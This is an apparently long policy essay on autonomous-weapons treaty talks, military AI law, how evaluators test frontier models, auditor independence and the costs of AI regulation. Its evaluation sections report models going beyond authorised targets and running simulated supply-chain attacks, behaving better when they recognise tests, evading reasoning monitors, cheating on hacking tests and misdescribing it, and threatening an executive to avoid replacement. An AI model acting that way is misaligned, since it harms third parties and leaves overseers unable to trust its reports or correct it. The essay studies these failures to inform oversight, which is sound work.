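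Others wanted to move much faster. Løvold (2026) reported in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027, with a draft protocol that same year. Peru's ambassador, who chaired the relevant committee, then suggested a compromise deadline of 2028.

The conference ran through its last night and ended shortly before 5 a.m. on 21 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which relays a report in The Guardian, the new mandate is for the parties "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that might not be legally binding. The experts have until 2028. They will also recommend whether the text should be binding, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026). Reports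 differ on who was to blame. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, wrote that Russia had blocked formal negotiations, while the headline of JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) names both Russia and the United States.

The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate", but "collapse" is too strong a word for the outcome. Under the old mandate, the experts could only formulate elements of an instrument. They are now supposed to write the instrument itself, but Russia or the United States can still block the result.

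Most governments want more legal limits on autonomous weapons. In 2023, 164 states voted in a UN General Assembly committee for the first resolution on these weapons, according to the ICRC, though the Assembly can't bind its members on such matters. On 29 October 2026, 163 voted for the latest one, as Løvold reported in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026). The United States voted for the 2023 resolution but against the 2025 one. In the 2025 resolution, the Assembly asked the CCW's parties to finish their elements "with a view to future negotiations".

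### Whether a treaty would work

Russia, China, India and the United States all accepted a definition of an autonomous weapon in the September agreement, which weakens opponents' earlier objection that nobody could define one. The definition builds on earlier drafts such as the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), which described a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention. Lawyers could still argue about borderline cases, such as who selected the target when an operator marks a column of 30 vehicles and the drone decides which to hit. Courts handle comparable cases in most areas of law.

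Verification is a harder problem. An inspector can count missiles, but the same drone can fly with or without a person choosing its targets, and an army could switch between the two with a software update after the inspector left. A treaty could require weapons to keep secure logs of who approved each strike, and although few armies would hand over those logs during a war, a court might get them afterwards.

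The ban on blinding lasers has no inspections, yet no army is known to have used such lasers widely since it was adopted. This is encouraging, but armies gave up little, because a laser that blinds soldiers adds little to weapons that kill them. Autonomous weapons are more like landmines, which are cheap and useful. The 1997 landmine treaty has evidently saved many lives without strict verification. It relies mainly on countries' own reports, but more than 160 states joined, and recorded casualties from mines and abandoned explosives fell by more than half between 1999 and 2013, though they have risen since.

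The landmine treaty also supports the objection that honest countries would be at a disadvantage. Russia, China and the United States never joined. Finland, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, which all border Russia, withdrew after the invasion of Ukraine because they decided they needed mines again. At the September meeting, Singapore said that a treaty on autonomous weapons without the states most able to build them would "hardly be considered effective".

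Under the two-tier proposal, a law-abiding army could still use autonomous weapons against the missiles, drones and tanks of an enemy that broke the ban. It would be at a disadvantage only in hunting soldiers, though that disadvantage would matter, since drones already kill many soldiers in Ukraine. But powerful states would also benefit from the ban. Once factories mass-produce machines that hunt people, militias and terrorists will get them too, and a ban would at least make them harder to buy.

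Supporters of a treaty could also stop waiting for consensus. Talks under the CCW in 1996 produced only restrictions on landmines, so Canada led negotiations elsewhere that produced a full ban within about a year. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a campaign coalition, counts more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text, including 66 parties to the convention. That is just over half of the 128 parties, and a majority can call a conference on a new protocol. South Africa, which wants a treaty, warned that moving the talks elsewhere could deepen the divisions. A treaty without Russia and the United States would probably do more to discourage sales and shape opinion than to change either country's army soon.

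### Military AI in American law

A country can also limit its own forces without waiting for a treaty. In March 2026, soon after the Pentagon broke with Anthropic, Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, introduced the AI Guardrails Act. It would bar the Defense Department from killing with autonomous weapons without a person's authorisation, using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, or using AI to launch a nuclear weapon. The bill would give legal force to limits much like Anthropic's two, and those limits would apply whichever company's model the department used.

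The bill's effect would depend on what counts as authorisation. If a commander can authorise every strike by launching a drone that hunts for targets for an hour, the bill would change little. If a person has to approve each target, the bill would be stricter than the ICRC's proposal, which allows an autonomous attack on a tank. The limit on surveillance would cover the NSA but not the FBI or the immigration authorities, which can buy the same data from brokers.

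So far Congress has mostly asked for information. Under the defence authorization act for 2025, the Pentagon must report regularly on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys. The act for 2026 requires the Pentagon to notify Congress when it waives the review in Directive 3000.09. These duties have the same limitation as the disclosure rules for AI companies, because Congress may learn about a weapon and still be unable to stop it quickly. The defence act is the obvious place for Slotkin's prohibitions, because Congress passes one every year. If the act for 2027 leaves them out, she will have to reintroduce her bill in the new Congress.

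### Nuclear weapons

Human control is least controversial for nuclear weapons. In the defence act for 2025, Congress declared as US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The declaration carries no penalty and forbids no particular system. A 2023 bill by Senator Edward Markey and Representative Ted Lieu would have denied funding for any autonomous system that could launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control, but Congress did not pass it.

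On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. China had not said this jointly with the United States before. The commitment is a sentence in the two governments' accounts of their meeting. It defines no terms, provides for no inspections, and does not include Russia. Both sides probably gave up little by agreeing to it, because few leaders want a machine to be able to start a nuclear war without them.

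Rules about nuclear launch decisions also leave out the warning systems that inform them. In September 1983, Soviet satellites reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because a real attack would have involved far more missiles. If an AI system gave a president the same false report with great confidence, a person would still make the decision, but might make it wrongly. AI could also make such reports more reliable by comparing data from more sensors. A useful rule would cover early warning too, for instance by requiring confirmation from sensors that don't share the same software.

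### The military exemption in the EU AI Act

Article 2 of the European Union's AI Act exempts AI systems that public bodies or private companies sell or use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A drone sold and used only for military purposes would therefore be exempt, but if its manufacturer also sold the recognition software to the police, the manufacturer would have to comply with the Act for that use.

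Legislators based the exemption on the EU's treaties, which leave national security to the member states. They also wrote in the Act's preamble that international law was the more appropriate framework for regulating AI in the use of lethal force. That leaves the existing laws of war, and whatever the experts in Geneva can agree on by 2028, to limit autonomous weapons. In the meantime, any member state's parliament could put the ICRC's limits into national law, though those limits would bind only that country's forces.

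## Whether tests and auditors can identify a dangerous model

The Pentagon requires realistic tests of an autonomous weapon before troops may use it. Audits, licences and stop orders for frontier models similarly depend on someone measuring what a model can do, predicting what it will do in use, and reporting both honestly. Evaluators became good at measuring dangerous abilities in 2026, but they still can't predict behaviour well. Most private evaluators also depend for work on companies that could hire somebody else.

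### Hacking

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests hacking ability partly with cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model has to break into step by step. In April it had Claude Mythos Preview attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. No model had completed it before, and the next best model averaged 16 steps.

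A month later AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview. It finished the same attack in 6 of 10 attempts, and it finished a second range that the earlier version had failed to finish in 3 of 10 (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). A licence would have to name a specific version of a model, because a model with the same name may be much more capable a month later.

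The April score also depended on how much computation AISI allowed. The model was still making progress when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens per attempt, and AISI expected a higher limit to raise the score. A model that fails such a test may therefore still be able to carry out the attack if given more computation.

By December AISI had a much harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, but two newer OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded whenever they completed a run, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, and that its fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. Twelve out of twelve is strong evidence. If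 the model's true success rate were 78 per cent, the chance of a perfect score would be only

0.78¹² ≈ 5 per cent.

But AISI had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The result therefore doesn't show that a criminal with an ordinary account could do the same to a real company. Irregular, a private evaluator, reached a more limited conclusion in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, finding a meaningful risk to real systems but no successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

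Once a model gets a perfect score on a test, that test also can't show whether the next model is more capable. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that AISI estimated in November 2025 that AI models' hacking ability was doubling every eight months. By February, AISI had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, and new models then improved faster than even that. A regulator that wrote a specific test into its rules would probably have to replace the test within a year.

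Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the most careful public review of one model's hacking ability, answered only half of what an official would want to know. An attacker has to find a flaw in software and then work out how to exploit it. For exploits, the review used about fifteen benchmarks to estimate that the model was seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. So the jump was real, though its size is uncertain.

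Every public benchmark for finding software flaws was too easy to separate the best models. Epoch AI instead counted the serious flaws recorded at 21 organisations, which exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142 per cent in April and 262 per cent in May. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in credits to look for flaws, and earlier models might have found many of the same ones for the same money. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, heavily audited software that other AI tools had already searched. Epoch AI suspects that the model's practical advantage is mostly that it raises fewer false alarms and ranks flaws better. A tester could settle whether a new model is better at finding flaws by giving it and an old model the same code and budget.

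### Biology and Chinese models

Outside evaluators also test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, got access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October, sent OpenAI preliminary findings four days later, and delivered its final report on 13 November. OpenAI released the model on 17 November.

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) reports that the model scored about 61 per cent on a difficult virology test, compared with 21.6 per cent for human experts. The score excludes questions the model refused to answer. Passing a virology test doesn't demonstrate the ability to grow a virus, and evaluators can't ethically test the whole process.

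SecureBio's most useful finding was a weakness in the model's safeguards, the sort of result that supporters of outside testing hope for. Companies that make DNA to order screen for dangerous sequences, and one test asks the model to help evade that screening. With OpenAI's separate biology filters switched off, the first version refused only 2.1 per cent of requests, where earlier models had refused all of them. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused every request. The versions with all their public safeguards had refused throughout, so customers were probably never exposed, but anyone who got past the filters would have faced one less layer of protection.

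CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, has published less about unreleased American models than about Chinese ones. In July it judged that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, with abilities similar to those of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025. CAISI and AISI jointly found that another Chinese model, Kimi K3, trailed the leading American closed models in hacking. These assessments help officials estimate how long they have before dangerous abilities spread.

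### Predicting what a model will do

After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 per cent of the time. GPT-6 Astra never did, and OpenAI called it "our most aligned model".

AISI tested for similar behaviour before GPT-6 Astra's release and ranked the two models in the opposite order. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that Astra attacked targets outside its task more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did. Astra created fake identities and pushed malicious code into simulated software projects. Constantin (2026) reports that it ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of AISI's simulations.

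Both results can be right, because the tests differed. AISI used another AI model to simulate the whole scenario and switched off the filters meant to block such attacks. OpenAI modelled its test on an incident it was already trying hard to prevent, and a developer can fix the behaviour it is looking for without fixing related behaviour elsewhere. A regulator with only OpenAI's score would have concluded that the problem was solved. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a warning that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

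Even a perfect score on a realistic test leaves room for rare failures. If a model misbehaves in none of 300 independent trials, the 95 per cent upper limit on its true rate of misbehaviour is about

3 ÷ 300 = 1 per cent.

A company that ran the model a million times a day could then still have up to 10,000 incidents a day.

### Models that recognise tests

A model that behaves better when it recognises a test makes the problem worse. Suppose it misbehaves in 10 per cent of real tasks, but never when it knows that someone is testing it. If it recognises 40 per cent of tests, evaluators will measure a rate of

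10% × (1 − 0.4) = 6 per cent.

If its successor misbehaves just as often in real use but recognises 95 per cent of tests, the measured rate will be 0.5 per cent, and the developer will seem to have made the model twelve times safer.

Researchers at OpenAI accept that models' awareness of being tested has already influenced results. Forkast reports that the evaluator Apollo Research found such awareness in 41.1 per cent of GPT-6 Astra's samples at high reasoning effort. According to OpenAI's system card, cited by Mowshowitz (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of it than GPT-6 Astra and was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Mowshowitz argues that if a model notices more tests and its alignment scores stay about the same, the developer is losing ground. That is plausible but not certain, because a model can notice a test without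 changing its behaviour.

Evaluators have had trouble assessing models that recognise when they are being tested. In October 2025 Anthropic withheld its full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on scenarios involving blackmail and murder. The company explained, in a passage quoted by Willison (2025), that the model often wrote that it was in a test and probably recognised other tests without writing so. Apollo Research received two early versions of Claude Opus 4.6, on 24 and 26 January 2026. According to Ivanov, Apollo said it couldn't properly assess the model's alignment, partly because the model recognised tests so often.

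Behavioural tests can also exaggerate the danger. In Anthropic's blackmail study, models threatened a fictional executive to avoid being replaced. One of the researchers, Aengus Lynch, acknowledged in Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* that the team closed off the model's options until the harmful one looked best. He replied to critics that the model could always have accepted being replaced. He is right that a trustworthy model should have done so, but a regulator can't use the study to estimate how often a model will face such a choice in actual use.

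Asking a model about its own behaviour doesn't help much. Every model tested in AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* sometimes tried to cheat on hacking tests, such as by searching the internet for solutions. When AISI asked the models about the cheating, they described it as wrong less than half the time, and their written reasoning often didn't mention it. More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less than others, which suggests that training methods matter more than ability. Cheating can also make a model look more capable than it is. AISI's staff read transcripts by hand to prevent this, but cheating significantly affected an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models.

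### Auditors chosen and paid by the company

The best evidence on auditors' honesty comes from factories in India. The state of Gujarat required many polluting factories to hire an environmental auditor, who reported to the state's pollution regulator. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with the regulator, which they describe in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They randomly moved 233 of 473 factories to a new system and left the others to choose and pay their own auditors. The new system made four changes:

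- The experimenters assigned auditors to factories at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a common pool.
- Independent staff repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their measurements were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of factories exceeded the limit for particulates. The repeat measurements put the true figure at 59 per cent. Out of 100 factories, then, about 59 broke the limit and auditors reported seven. Even if all seven reports were correct, the share of clean reports that were false would be

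(59 − 7) ÷ 93 ≈ 56 per cent.

A regulator who knew that 59 per cent of factories were breaking the limit would have learned almost nothing more about a particular factory from a clean audit report.

Auditors under the new system were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. The factories also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. This reduction was modest, but it shows that honest reports changed what companies did.

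Under Trump's September accord, the six companies will hire their own auditors, as companies did under Gujarat's old system. The accord is weaker in one respect, because its auditors will report their findings to the company's board, while Gujarat's had to report to the regulator. Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, verifiers would report to the government, but the company would still hire them. Congress could adopt the Gujarat reforms by charging developers a fee, using the money to pay verifiers, and having CAISI repeat some of their tests.

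The comparison with AI evaluation has limits. An auditor in Gujarat compared a measurement with a legal limit, whereas an AI evaluator has to decide which tests to run and how thoroughly to run them. An evaluator who wanted to please a client could stop testing early without reporting a false number. Random assignment also works better with many similar auditors than with a few specialists. Because the experiment changed several things at once, it doesn't show that random assignment alone would have been enough.

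AI audits are in one respect easier to check than audits of a factory's emissions, which change from day to day. A company can store a model's exact parameters and let a second team repeat the test on them.

AI evaluators also depend on companies for access. An evaluator that takes no payment may still worry that it will lose early access to the next model if it publishes a harsh report. A legal right of access would remove that worry, but a common pool of money wouldn't. SecureBio's report on GPT-6.2 Astra shows that an evaluator can publish an unwelcome finding under the present system, but OpenAI had already fixed the problem, so publication did the company little harm.

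### Staff, money and access

By early May, CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments and had agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026). Meta was not on the list. CAISI's predecessor signed its first agreements in August 2024, so the rate has been about two assessments a month, or 24 a year. If five developers each released six models a year, CAISI would have to assess 30, which seems achievable with some extra staff. If each developer also submitted two internal versions a month, the total would be

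30 + 5 × 2 × 12 = 150,

or about six times what CAISI has managed. A decision to block a product also needs more careful work than a voluntary assessment, because the company may challenge it in court.

Congress has given CAISI roughly $10 million a year, far less than Britain spends on AISI. CAISI mostly needs people who can build difficult tests and read long transcripts, and frontier developers want to hire them too. Computing is a smaller expense, at $50 for a successful attack on Zero Energy.

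Testers get good access when the company cooperates. AISI can switch off developers' cyber filters for its tests, and OpenAI gave SecureBio a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without biological safeguards. But AISI did not have full access to the reasoning of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 for its study of cheating. CAISI's agreements cover tests before and after release, according to NIST, the standards agency that houses it, but companies can withdraw from them.

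SecureBio had 22 days between first access and release, and 11 with the updated version. The 30 days in Trump's June order would be an improvement, but developers don't have to offer them. AISI warns that faster releases may leave outside evaluators too little time to check for cheating. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside companies, where they could start earlier. They would need their own secure test systems, as AISI learned from the incident during its tests.

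An accountancy firm could soon check whether a company follows its published safety plan, as the FRONTIER Act's annual audit requires. Judging whether the plan is good enough takes specialists, who tend to cover one field each. SecureBio tests models for biological risks and Irregular tests them for hacking, but the accord's auditors are supposed to cover both, plus chemical threats and alignment. The six companies could hire firms by 31 December, but there are probably too few qualified people to do all of that well by then.

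### Which results justify a licence

A regulator should refuse a licence only with evidence that the model is dangerous in conditions close to real use. Weaker results are still worth publishing because other researchers can try to repeat them.

| Result | What it would justify |
| --- | --- |
| Outside testers repeatedly complete a serious attack with the public safeguards on | Refusing a licence, or a stop order |
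| They succeed only with the safeguards off, and the company runs the model itself | A licence on condition that the safeguards hold and the parameters are secure |
| They succeed only with the safeguards off, and the model is open-weight | Refusing a licence, because users can remove the safeguards |
| The model takes unauthorised actions in a simulation | Disclosure, and stricter containment while researchers look for the cause |
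| The model behaves well in every test | Disclosure only |
| The company reports a result that nobody outside has repeated | Disclosure only |

GPT-6.2 Astra's success on Zero Energy falls in the second row. OpenAI rated the model "Critical" for cybersecurity, the top level of its own scale. That is a reasonable basis for a licensing system covering hacking ability, and SecureBio's work suggests that one for biology may be feasible too. Neither would require predicting how a model will behave when nobody is asking it to do harm.

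For that danger, a licence based on good test behaviour could be as misleading as a clean audit in Gujarat. A regulator could instead require containment and monitoring that would still work if the model behaved badly, and an auditor can check those safeguards directly. For example, OpenAI's monitors were switched off during the tests that led to the attack on Hugging Face, and an auditor could have discovered that without knowing the model's intentions.

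## What regulation costs, and who gains from it

Containment, monitoring and audits cost money and take engineers' time. Opponents of binding rules say these requirements would slow useful work, protect the largest companies, end the publication of open-weight models and give China the lead. A frontier developer can easily afford to comply with most of the proposed rules, but the objection about open-weight models is serious.

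### The cost of compliance

Critics of the EU's AI Act often quote an estimate that compliance could add up to 17 per cent to the cost of an AI system. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) repeats it, along with a figure of up to €400,000 for some systems. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) traces the 17 per cent to a 2021 study by Laurer and colleagues, from a time when the draft act had no rules for general-purpose models. The study estimated the cost of the rules for "high-risk" uses, such as software that screens job applicants, and 17 per cent was the upper limit for a company that was not already doing any of the required work.

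Even if the figure did apply to frontier models, the largest developers could pay. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) puts the training programme for a 2026 frontier model in the hundreds of millions of dollars, and cites projections of $1 billion to $3 billion for late 2027. If a developer spent $2 billion a year on a new model, compliance would cost

0.17 × $2 billion = $340 million.

For a developer with revenue of $40 billion, that is less than 1 per cent of revenue.

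Complying with SB 53 and the federal bills mainly takes staff and outside auditors. If the same developer hired 200 people at $500,000 each and paid a licensed verifier $50 million, it would spend $150 million a year, or less than 0.4 per cent of revenue. SB 53 alone probably costs much less, since it requires no verifier and the leading companies already did most of what it requires. A company at SB 53's revenue threshold of $500 million couldn't afford 200 compliance staff, but complying with the law takes far fewer.

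Delay can cost more than paperwork. If a new model would raise the developer's revenue by a fifth, a 30-day wait for approval would cost it

0.2 × $40 billion × 30 ÷ 365 ≈ $660 million.

That is more than four times the cost of the staff and the verifier, and about 66 times what Congress gives CAISI in a year. Users would also wait a month for the model. Hiring too few reviewers for a licensing system would therefore cost more than it saved.

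### French labour law and European apps

The best-known evidence that regulation reduces innovation comes from France, where a firm that reaches 50 employees must set up a works council, share profits with its staff and follow a stricter procedure for large layoffs. *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (2023), by Philippe Aghion, Antonin Bergeaud and John Van Reenen, compared the patents of firms on either side of that threshold. The share of firms that patented generally rose with size, but it dropped sharply just below 50 employees. When demand from abroad grew, most firms patented more, but those just below the threshold responded much less because they had less reason to invent something that would make them grow.

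The economists fitted a model to these data and estimated that the rules worked like a tax of about 2.5 per cent on profits and reduced innovation across the economy by 5 to 6 per cent. Almost all the loss was in incremental inventions. The rules had little effect on radical inventions, which the economists identified partly by how often later patents cited them.

A French firm could avoid the rules by staying at 49 employees, but a developer can't stay small and compete at the frontier. The largest developers are far above every threshold in the American bills. The French result might apply to a company with revenue of $490 million, but few investors would give up growth to avoid writing a safety framework.

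The European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, took effect in May 2018. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), the economist Rebecca Janssen and her colleagues studied the law's effect on 4.1 million apps in Google's app store between 2016 and 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared after the law took effect, and the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. Using a model of the market, they estimated that the law reduced both the use of apps and their value to consumers by about a third in the long run. Nobody can tell in advance which new apps will succeed, so some of the apps that were never launched would have become popular.

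These effects are large, but the study mainly compares the store before and after the law, and other changes at Google in 2018 may explain part of the fall. The GDPR also covered far more developers than the frontier laws do, from Google to hobbyists with free torch apps. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) counted fewer than ten developers with models trained with more than 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations. It estimated that training a model at California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations costs about $100 million, and a company that can spend that much can also afford legal advice. The app study is a better warning about the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses, which do apply to small businesses.

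### Whether rules protect the largest companies

In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that industries often obtain the regulation they want and use it to keep out competitors, which economists call regulatory capture. It doesn't require corruption, because a rule that costs every company the same amount can favor the largest ones. A cost of $10 million a year would be minor for a company with revenue of $40 billion but could close one with revenue of $20 million.

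The GDPR seems to have had this effect for a while. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg, in *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), tracked which outside technology suppliers more than 27,000 websites used. In the week after the law took effect, websites cut their use of these suppliers by 15 per cent for visitors from the EU. They mostly kept the big ones, so market concentration rose by 17 per cent, which largely benefited Google and Facebook. By the end of 2018 the overall change had faded, but it persisted in advertising, which regulators were watching most closely.

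Most American proposals try to avoid this by exempting small developers. A draft federal statute by Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, would also limit transparency duties to the largest developers. But the exemptions reduce safety, because a small company can also build a dangerous model. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* describes thresholds based on a developer's size as generally undesirable. Legislators could keep the exemption for paperwork but drop it for models that tests show to have dangerous abilities.

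The clearest case of an advantage for large companies in 2026 came from a voluntary system, the White House's unpublished framework for reviewing models. *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House largely left smaller and open-source developers out of the preview, and that the coalition that asked Trump to publish the framework objected that secrecy entrenches the biggest developers. A start-up that doesn't know the terms can't design its model to meet them or tell investors how long a review might take. The government could remove this advantage by publishing the procedure, but publishing a strict rule wouldn't remove the cost of complying with it.

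The large companies' lobbying doesn't fit the theory that they want strict rules to keep out rivals. OpenAI advocated licensing in 2023. But when California's legislature was about to vote on Senator Scott Wiener's stricter bill in 2024, OpenAI opposed it and claimed that companies would leave the state, according to Fortune (2024). Newsom vetoed the bill, so nobody could test the prediction. OpenAI and Anthropic have remained in San Francisco under SB 53, but that law is much weaker.

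By June 2026 OpenAI was proposing a federal law that would copy the main provisions of state laws in California, New York and Illinois and override the states, according to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026). Anthropic's leaked October draft would also have overridden many state laws. Hashim wrote that the draft "reads like Anthropic's business interests winning out over its purported safety concerns". The companies appear to prefer one undemanding national rule that states can't strengthen. If so, regulatory capture is more likely to produce a weak law than an excessively strict one.

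Ball gives a better reason for overriding state laws, which is that a patchwork of rules burdens start-ups and open-source projects in particular. That would be a strong argument against 50 different laws on chatbots, but the existing state laws on frontier models put most of their duties on large developers, who would also bear most of the cost of any differences. In her office's announcement, Representative Sara Jacobs called the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states. If ten states each required a different report, a developer might need a few dozen more employees, which it could afford. Ten different approval procedures would be much worse, because the slowest could hold up a release everywhere.

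### Recall duties and altered copies

An open-weight model lets a hospital analyse patients' records without sending them to another company, and lets researchers examine how the model works. Users can adapt it to a rare language or a specialised job. Hedlin (2026) points out in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that users can also often remove the model's safeguards easily.

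Many proposed rules are written for developers who still control their models. A company that has published a model's parameters can respond to a stop order only by deleting its own copy and asking everyone else to do the same. A duty to keep a working kill switch has the same problem, since users can remove the switch. Incident reporting is also difficult because, as the California report notes, developers of open models may not know how people use them, and so might learn about an accident from the news.

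The SAFE AI Act draft would make a developer liable for unintended actions its model takes against third parties, but it is hard to decide whether that should cover models other people have altered. Suppose a stranger downloads a model, trains it to stop refusing requests and connects it to hacking tools, and it then breaks into a hospital the stranger never meant to attack. If the original developer has to pay, it is responsible for changes it didn't make and couldn't prevent. There may be thousands of altered copies, so no insurer could estimate the risk. If the developer doesn't have to pay, a careless company could publish a dangerous model and leave the victims to find the person who altered it.

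Supporters of strict liability can reasonably reply that American courts have long made companies that use explosives pay for accidental damage even if they were careful, and that developers should take more care before publishing a model because they can't recall it afterwards. The Future of Life Institute (2026) similarly argues for its model bill on the grounds that strict liability would give developers "a powerful incentive to make their models safe before release".

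The institute's bill would be especially hard on open-weight developers. Their licences commonly disclaim responsibility, but the bill would bar liability waivers and void contracts that make others cover a frontier developer's losses. Victims would have six years to sue after discovering their injury, so they could sue over a model published ten years earlier. Given these risks, a company might reasonably decide never to publish an open-weight model.

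The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act did not address open-weight models when they announced their outline in November. Representative Don Beyer said then that they were still asking experts to comment on the text, so they may yet decide who is responsible for an altered copy of such a model.

One solution is to impose the developer's duties before it publishes the model, while it can still meet them. The developer would have to test the model with its safeguards removed, and again after the kind of retraining a competent criminal could afford. If the model passed, the developer would not be liable for later alterations that the tests could not have predicted. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* (2026) proposes a safe harbour for open weights, meaning legal protection for developers who meet set conditions. Conditions like these would still, rightly, prevent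 the publication of some models, such as those best at hacking.

Commercial interests are easy to see in the debate over open weights. In July Nvidia, which sells chips to almost anyone who runs a model, organised an open letter defending open weights after the Trump administration had considered limiting them. OpenAI and Google signed a few days late. Anthropic, which has never published an open-weight model, did not sign. It said it opposed a ban on open-weight models, but Mike Masnick of Techdirt accused it of wanting to ban "everything that makes them good". Anthropic's position would protect its business, though that doesn't make its concerns about safety wrong.

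An American rule also can't stop a developer in Beijing from publishing a model. The testing requirement in Senators Hawley and Blumenthal's 2025 bill would cover open-source releases, according to Biometric Update. Most of the best open-weight models are Chinese, including GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, so a strict rule might push American users towards models that no American official had tested. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that controls can still work after publication, but only "at the right chokepoints". The US government could forbid American cloud companies from hosting a model, for instance, but it would struggle to find every private copy.

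Limiting which models American developers publish would still delay the spread of dangerous abilities. In July the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking, according to Hedlin. If American developers kept their best models closed, defenders would have roughly that long to fix their software before criminals could download a model of similar ability.

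### China's computing and its models

RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (May 2025) predicted that Chinese models would probably match American ones that year. The Chinese models came close but didn't catch up. In October 2026 DeepSeek researchers estimated internally that the gap was about three to six months, according to a report in The Information summarised in Parekh's *AI: China’s Growing US Tech Eclipse* (2026). The researchers had no obvious reason to exaggerate their own lag, and the British estimate for hacking is similar.

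The gap in computing is much larger. The table measures chips by how many Nvidia H100s would give the same performance on paper.

| | China | United States |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI chips from the leading designer, 2026 | Huawei: 880,000 H100 equivalents | Nvidia: 23 million |
| A leading AI data centre | Horinger: 81,000 | Colossus 2: about 1.1 million |
| Data centre capacity of all kinds, end of 2026 | Over 24 gigawatts | 56 gigawatts |

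The chip estimates come from Epoch AI, which puts Huawei's output at less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's. It expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind until at least 2030, mainly because China can't make enough fast memory or pack circuits densely enough. Nvidia sells many of its chips outside the United States, so the first row overstates the difference between the two countries.

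Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, used satellite photographs to estimate the capacity of Huawei's Horinger site in Inner Mongolia. They worked out the buildings' power supply from the rooftop cooling equipment, then used Huawei's sales to estimate which chips were inside. Their 90 per cent confidence interval runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100 equivalents. Even the upper end is about an eighth of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee, and they expect Horinger to remain far behind until at least 2028. The capacity figures in the last row are from Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*. They suggest that China is shorter of good chips than of buildings and electricity.

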